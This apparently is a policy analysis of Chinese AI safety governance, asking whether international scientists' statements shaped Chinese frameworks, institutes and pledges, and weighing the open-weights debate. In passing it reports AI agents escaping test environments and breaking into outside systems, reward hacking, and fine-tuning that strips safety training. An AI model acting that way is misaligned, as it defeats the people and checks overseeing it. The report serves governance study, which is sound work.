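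The reviewers praised Z.ai for being more transparent than its Chinese peers and for having some real arrangements for responding to incidents and limiting threats from models it uses internally. They also praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. But they attributed all three companies' marks largely to Chinese regulation, not to the companies' own leadership. They called it "complete passivity" to rely entirely on government guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

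Two of the seven reviewers, Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, have signed IDAIS statements. Both know the subject well, and Zeng knows Chinese practice better than most people who write about it abroad. Their involvement also means that the Index partly measures companies by the scientists' own standards. A low grade is therefore a better guide to how far a company falls short of what those scientists want than to how dangerous its models are.

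The method also favours companies that publish, because a company that tests its models thoroughly but discloses nothing would get much the same mark as one that does not test them. Z.ai answered the survey but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Developers that publish their models' weights can hardly do well on another indicator, which concerns protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training by users).

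The Index could not capture some signs of safety work. Chinese companies must test for political and other prohibited content before launching a public service, but they do not normally publish the results. CAICT's website summarises 43 practices under the domestic pledge, although Concordia AI found these too generic to show what any one company does. In October 2026, after the Index's cut-off date, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task).

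None of these activities is a test for biological weapons or self-replication, though a company could have run such tests privately. The lack of publication still matters for Z.ai and MiniMax, because their promises in Seoul included publishing.

Outsiders can partly fill the gap by testing the models themselves. Concordia's risk monitoring platform tests models in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It combines the results into a risk index for each model. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early summary, reported that the highest index reached by any model had risen over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The GPT and Claude models scored consistently low even though they were among the most capable, presumably because they had strong safeguards. Cyber risk for DeepSeek, Alibaba's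 Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell, which suggests that these companies had improved their safeguards without announcing it.

Concordia's later results were less encouraging. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the increase may come from new tests. Its later work with Z.ai also makes it a less independent judge of that company.

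Foreign governments can also test Chinese models. In August 2026, researchers reported that a Chinese model had got past the restrictions of a British test environment, according to The Standard.

### The dispute over open weights

The Britons did not need a Chinese company's permission to examine the model because anyone can download it. Fu Ying made a similar point in her dispute with Yoshua Bengio in February 2025, when she argued that openness makes flaws easier to find. Bengio was more worried about what malicious people could do with the same access.

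Tse and colleagues supply much of the evidence for Fu's side. With access to the weights, outside researchers can check whether a model behaves as its developer claims and attack it with the same tools criminals would use. Some research on how models work internally is impossible without that access. Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Z.ai's ledger of vulnerabilities is weaker support than it looks, because the company launched it before publishing the weights. The ledger therefore shows what defenders can do with early access, which a closed model can also provide.

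The same authors also give strong reasons to share Bengio's concern. An attacker can undo a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and can ask the model to write them. Advanced "unlearning" methods are meant to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, but researchers have defeated them by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

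Doing this to the largest models takes a lot of money and skill, so Tse and colleagues think the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But if just one of them succeeds, it can publish the stripped version for ordinary users to download.

Fu's argument leaves out the step between finding a flaw and fixing it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for everyone at once, but a correction to an open-weight model reaches only those who install it. The danger that concerns Bengio is also often an ability rather than a flaw. If a model can help someone attack a hospital network, inspecting it will reveal the ability but will not remove it from copies already in circulation.

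The two sides might still agree on particular releases, because much depends on what attackers could already do without the new model. If its abilities are easily available elsewhere, publishing it adds little risk. Britain's AI Security Institute examined part of this question in July 2026 by asking how far leading open-weight models were behind the frontier in cyber abilities. Bengio does not oppose openness in every case. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

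Commercial interests influence the public argument over open models. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned about open models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, whose business benefits when open models are popular.

Developers could at least partly satisfy both sides by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences and cite studies in which filtered models resisted malicious retraining much better, with no loss on unrelated tasks. The London signatories also asked for such filtering. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool, and researchers do not yet know exactly which training material produces which abilities.

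The Chinese government has asked for less. TC260 does not ask developers to withhold a model whose safeguards are easy to remove. Under its Framework, developers and open-source communities should agree on rules, tell users about the risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. (Tse and colleagues attribute these provisions to the 2025 edition but cite the 2026 one.) Such prohibitions are weak in practice. Z.ai's MIT licence for GLM-5.3 contains none, and restrictions on a model often disappear when people modify it and upload it again.

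The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. The Z.ai and Concordia framework is an attempt to write such guidelines, but no ministry has told other developers to follow it.

Beijing may restrict open weights for other reasons. In July 2026 officials and Chinese AI companies discussed export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The officials were also considering how to punish the theft or leak of Chinese model technology, so they seem to have been at least as concerned with protecting that technology as with preventing misuse. That October, Concordia wrote that China's new AI export controls did not mean the end of open weights.

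Some company employees have helped to write stricter advice than their employers have accepted. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report that Zeng Yi co-led, lists staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax, Baidu and Huawei among its contributors. The report recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous abilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls on governments and companies to coordinate their rules for open models, and to let others check whether companies keep their safety commitments. The recommendations do not bind the contributors' employers, since the report carries a notice that it does not represent any institution's position. Nobody from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot is among the listed contributors.

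## Did the statements cause the changes?

Chinese officials, institutes and companies now use much of the scientists' vocabulary but have accepted few of their demands. It is hard to know whether the statements caused even that much, because the people who signed them also advised ministries, wrote papers and attended government summits, and the same ideas reached the Chinese government by all of those routes. Showing that the statements had an effect would require evidence that Chinese policy would be different today if nobody had signed them in Oxford, Beijing or Venice.

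### What would count as evidence

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative came out eleven days before the Oxford statement, so the statement cannot have shaped it. The order of events is weaker evidence that a statement did influence a later text, because so much else happened in the following year. A Chinese text from the autumn of 2024 came after the Beijing red lines, but also after the Bletchley and Seoul summits, the *Science* article by Bengio, Yao and others, and the Third Plenum.

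Shared wording is better evidence, but only if it is unusual. Many governments want AI to stay under human control, so finding that phrase in two texts is very weak evidence that one influenced the other. When two texts share most of a sentence, as CnAISDA's launch document and the Chinese summary of the Venice statement do, the later drafter almost certainly had the earlier text. Even then, the drafter's superiors might have made the same decisions without it.

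Access to drafters would have given signatories only an opportunity to influence them. Such access is easy to overrate in China, where professors routinely advise ministries. Xue Lan chaired a ministry's expert committee years before the first dialogue, so an official who took his advice in 2024 may have done so because Xue was already a trusted adviser, not because he had signed a statement.

An official saying that one of the scientists' statements had changed a draft would come closest to settling the matter, but no Chinese official is known to have said so in public. When officials explain where their documents come from, they credit Xi. TC260 wrote that it had formulated the first Framework to implement Xi's Initiative, and Xinhua gives the same reason for the first two editions. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article for the state's *Science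 and Technology Daily*, also ties the first edition to the Initiative. CAICT was a little more forthcoming in the preface to its *人工智能风险治理报告* (December 2024), a report on governing AI risk. It quotes the Initiative and then says that it drew widely on international action, the efforts of other economies and industry practice.

Crediting Xi has no downside for a Chinese author and protects the document, so these acknowledgments are also weak evidence against the scientists' influence. The participants are biased the other way, towards crediting the statements. The closest thing to testimony that the scientists had influence is a remark in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' own press release, that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines.

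### The loss-of-control passage in the first Framework

The first Framework's sentence about an AI that copies itself and tries to seize control appeared six months after the Beijing red lines. That timing is consistent with influence from the red lines, but equally consistent with influence from several other sources. On 27 May 2024 Tsinghua's school of public policy posted a full Chinese translation of the *Science* article, under the title *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The article warns of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. The Framework's drafters could have read it in Chinese more than three months before the Framework appeared.

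TC260's own record is stronger evidence against the claim. Its technical guidance on deception and other long-term risks dates from February 2024, a month before the Beijing meeting, so the Beijing statement cannot have first drawn the committee's attention to these dangers. The Oxford statement had already been published, but it named no red lines.

The wording does not help much in identifying the cause either. The passage omits deception, which was in both the Beijing statement and TC260's February guidance, so the drafters do not seem to have worked from a list.

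Nobody has publicly tied a signatory to the drafting of the first edition. Sheehan and Singer found that research laboratories and universities did appear in the acknowledgments a year later, so the signatories' colleagues had a way to contribute by 2025, if not earlier. Drafters could also have learned about foreign concerns from foreign governments. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* shows that CAC, which guides the Framework, was in the Chinese delegation to the 2024 AI dialogue with the United States. The Foreign Ministry led the delegation, which also included MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission.

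The only testimony attributes the passage to Xi's Initiative, but the Initiative cannot be the whole source. It calls for human control and does not describe a machine that copies itself, so that detail must have come from an expert or an expert text. The Beijing statement may be the source, but the passage would quite likely exist without it.

### The creation of CnAISDA

The case for influence is much stronger for a Chinese safety institute, although the timing still makes the British and American institutes a more likely cause. Chinese experts began to discuss a safety institute seven months after Britain and the United States announced theirs, and three months before the Venice signatories asked governments to fund such bodies.

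The founders drew on the scientists' statements, and evidently on foreign institutes as well. In the opening of their launch document, which Singer and colleagues reprint, they cite "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" and the intergovernmental summits as signs that countries are willing to cooperate. In the same paragraph, they describe foreign institutes as working on evaluation, research and standards. Singer and colleagues point out that these largely match the three functions Britain gave its own institute in 2023.

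Signatories founded the association, so its founders certainly knew of the statement. But this also weakens the inference that the statement caused the change, because when the same people write a request and carry it out, the request may have been a step in a plan they already had.

Singer and colleagues have the best testimony, because they conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media articles and party documents. They list the Oxford statement among the events that embedded Chinese experts in the international discussion. But they trace the institute itself to Bletchley, and say the new British and American institutes made leading Chinese thinkers want a counterpart.

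Without the IDAIS statements, those institutes would still have existed, their network would still have met without China, and Yao and Xue would still have worked at Tsinghua. China would probably have founded something similar, but it might well have had a different subject, as the French and Indian institutes did. The scientists' influence is easiest to see in the Chinese founders' choice to write about catastrophic and existential risks, red lines and early warning.

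### Rival explanations

The older doctrine of controllable AI explains the calls for early warning and human control, which Chinese officials and their advisers had made before the first dialogue. An official who had repeated "safe, reliable and controllable" for years could add a sentence about runaway AI without contradicting anyone. But the doctrine would not have led a drafter to mention self-replication, which the scientists' statements explain better. Even so, Sheehan attributes much of the spread of such worries in China to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In June 2023, four months before the Oxford dialogue, the Beijing Academy of AI held a full-day forum on the safety of frontier AI with both Chinese and Western computer scientists.

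Government summits and foreign safety institutes best explain the form that Chinese initiatives took. China launched CnAISDA on the margins of a summit, as a network like the ones other countries were setting up, and CAICT's company pledge resembles the one from Seoul. Chinese experts were following these developments closely. In November 2024 Tsinghua CISS, which Fu Ying heads, published a briefing on the first meeting of the international network of institutes, to which China did not belong. Its researchers expected the meeting to lead global AI governance in a new direction. Less than three months later, Fu announced China's counterpart, CnAISDA.

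The summits do not explain the near-quotation from the Venice statement or the founders' interest in red lines. They are also not fully independent of the scientists. Bengio, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin all worked on the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, so part of any credit given to the summits belongs to the same people.

China's wish to take part in global rule-making explains why its officials attended at all. Sheehan notes that they had repeatedly worried about exclusion from international governance. The worry remained in September 2026, when a *China Daily* editorial objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This motive would account for speeches at the United Nations, an English-only website and a launch in Paris even if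 no scientist had signed anything.

It does not explain documents aimed at a Chinese audience well. TC260 suggested "one-click control" in a document released during a domestic cybersecurity week, and that would not have won China a seat in international discussions. The scientists' ideas explain such passages better, whichever route they took.

Concern for domestic stability best explains the rules that bind companies. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) observes that China defines AI risk in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security more explicitly than Western governments do. The compulsory checks on generated content follow from that definition, and the joint statements do not explain them. The same concern may have made officials receptive to talk of losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer describe the party's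 fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control.

Singer and colleagues add that Chinese leaders may worry more about dangers from Chinese models than from foreign products, which the country's internet controls keep away from most citizens. If so, their concern should have grown as DeepSeek and its competitors caught up, regardless of the scientists' statements. But AI could also cause disorder through unemployment, fraud and rumours, so the party's fear of disorder alone does not explain why drafters singled out models that copy themselves, which have yet to cause any disorder in China.

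Of the possible causes, the incidents of 2026 can be linked most clearly to particular sentences. In the 2026 edition, TC260 describes research and tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broke through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. That September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. A Chinese model also got past the limits of a British test environment. Outlook India identifies it as Kimi K3, from Moonshot.

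These events cannot explain anything written in 2024 or 2025, including the principle on preventing loss of control. The Shanghai signatories also wrote about deceptive systems before these events, and fourteen months before TC260 did. TC260's 2025 edition came out two months after the Shanghai statement but left out deception, which TC260 included only after the break-in at Hugging Face. The 2025 edition may have been nearly finished by July, but if the drafters considered the statement at all, it influenced them less than the incidents did.

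### Influence in the other direction

Chatham House warns that policymakers can "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" experts who are supposed to be independent, and that some scientists bring their own political views to their work. The warning deserves some weight because it comes from an article that otherwise recommends dialogues among scientists.

The statements contain possible traces of this. The Venice statement uses the phrase "global public good", which Xue's paper had used first, and two CAICT employees signed in Shanghai. Neither fact shows that a ministry dictated any of the wording, and Xue is a scholar with views of his own. But some matches between the statements and later Chinese documents may come from a common Chinese source.

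A government can also influence a statement without leaving a trace in any draft, because a scientist who advises it knows what it will tolerate and can leave out the rest before anyone objects. The London signatories concentrated on attacks by non-state actors, a danger the Chinese government can discuss without embarrassment. The English footnote printed by Tsinghua AIR defines these actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, which excludes a government's own hackers, as the Chinese footnote does. But that omission suited the US government as well, so it is not evidence of specifically Chinese pressure.

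The effect, if there is one, probably did more to help the statements spread than to weaken them. Chinese officials could find little in the London statement to reject on principle. But the closer a request is to what a government already wants, the harder it is to tell from a later Chinese rule who persuaded whom.

### The eleven requests

The table shows where the checklist's requests stood in autumn 2026. "In words" means officials or an official drafting body have endorsed at least part of the request without requiring anyone to comply.

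| Request | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register models and training runs above a threshold | In words | TC260 proposed registering systems above a threshold in 2024 but gave no figure |
| 2. Independent audits of frontier developers | In words | An official at a drafting institute described third-party verification in 2026 |
| 3. Proof before deployment that a system will not cross the red lines | Not adopted | CAC's compulsory review before launch mainly concerns content |
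| 4. Power to terminate a dangerous system and all its copies | In words, in part | Circuit breakers and the blocking of agents; nothing reaches copies that others run |
| 5. Early-warning thresholds and safety cases | Not adopted | CnAISDA's English text mentions thresholds, but no ministry has set one |
| 6. An authority and a plan for AI incidents and catastrophes | In words | Xi and the State Council have called for monitoring and emergency response |
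| 7. One third of research budgets for safety | Not adopted | Neither the government nor the companies have promised a share |
| 8. An international agreement on red lines, with verification | Not adopted | WAICO sets no limits, and the talks with Washington have produced none |
| 9. Public evaluation of cyberattack and biological capabilities | In practice, without a rule | The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published such tests |
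| 10. Legal duty to test, and if necessary delay, models with strong cyber capabilities | Not adopted | Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by its own choice |
| 11. Compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | No evidence of adoption | The AI rules do not cover it; a duty of this kind would belong to biosecurity law |

None of the eleven has become binding. The sixth comes closest, because the amended Cybersecurity Law gives the state the task of monitoring and assessing AI risks. On a generous reading, this is partial adoption in law, but the law does not make any particular authority responsible for handling an AI catastrophe.

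The third request is the most telling failure. In the Venice statement, as reprinted by Gardels, the scientists wrote that developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems would not cross the red lines. China is unusually well equipped to impose this duty because its companies already need CAC's approval before they launch a public chatbot. CAC could add tests for deception or self-replication to that approval process, but the Chinese government has chosen to use it for other things.

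Even the favourable marks are weak evidence that the statements caused the changes. For registration, TC260 had an American model as well as the scientists' one, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report training runs above a set amount of computing power. The wording on emergency systems is Xi's. The ninth request appears in the London statement of April 2026, but the Shanghai laboratory had published its tests nine months earlier. Any influence there may have run from Chinese laboratories and foreign institutes to the scientists in London.

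### Spread without a treaty, or cheap talk

Singer and colleagues make the best case that the scientists matter. They argue that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty if domestic institutions take them up and adapt them. In their account, this depends on "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their position to push an idea until officials adopt it. They meet foreign colleagues, bring back a proposal and adapt it to suit the Chinese government's interests. The body this creates then gives them better standing for their next proposal. CnAISDA is the main example, and the company pledge is another.

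The later record fits this account fairly well. Loss of control got one sentence in 2024 and became a governing principle in 2025, and ministries then began work on a compulsory standard for agents. Sheehan and Singer expected TC260 to turn its guidance into binding standards faster than American agencies would. No foreign government had to make China do this. If the argument is right, the lack of a treaty is not fatal, and foreign scientists should put more effort into helping their Chinese colleagues than into drafting a treaty.

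However, diffusion is hard to distinguish from parallel evolution, and Singer and colleagues also describe the process as "parallel evolution guided by common technical understanding". If Chinese and foreign experts read the same research and separately reach the same conclusions, their policies will converge even if nobody signs a statement. Singer and colleagues' own evidence shows both processes at work. The launch document borrowed text, which is diffusion. Gao Wen's 2021 paper on runaway AI came two years before the first dialogue, which points to parallel evolution, although the paper drew on arguments already familiar abroad. Singer and colleagues also have some professional interest in the answer, since Guest works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which has published *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide meant to help organisers make such meetings as effective as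 possible.

Sceptics point first to the blank spaces in the table. After three years of statements, the government has not accepted any demand that would stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* called CnAISDA's significance "questionable" if it merely listed institutions without authority or resources, and said its main function would probably be to represent China in foreign dialogues. Chinese officials also seem to value foreign praise. According to an account of the 2025 plenary published on Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site, foreign colleagues highly appreciated the voluntary commitments of China's leading AI companies.

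On 14 September 2026 TC260 released its most alarming account yet of what AI might do, but in the same document it made promoting innovation its "first priority". CNA reports that the same day *China Daily* called proposals by American executives to slow frontier development a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, while the Foreign Ministry warned against "fearmongering". Suspicion of American companies is reasonable, but state media treated a call for restraint as a trick, whereas the Oxford and Beijing signatories wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous development.

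The sceptics are right about obligations, but "cheap talk" does not describe everything the Chinese government has written. Some of it appears in Chinese-language technical guidance for companies and regulators, with detailed controls for agents, which would be unnecessary if it were meant for foreigners. Non-binding language also sometimes becomes binding later, as it did when recommendations from CAICT's industry working groups preceded the rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

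AI Frontiers proposed a stricter test: whether CnAISDA can help move the whole system from speaking about frontier risks to reducing them. The mandatory standard for agents will be an early trial of that. If it requires developers to prove that they can stop an agent that resists, it will be the first binding example to support the diffusion argument. Even then, the scientists' statements would be only part of the explanation, because the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave Chinese regulators a separate reason to act.
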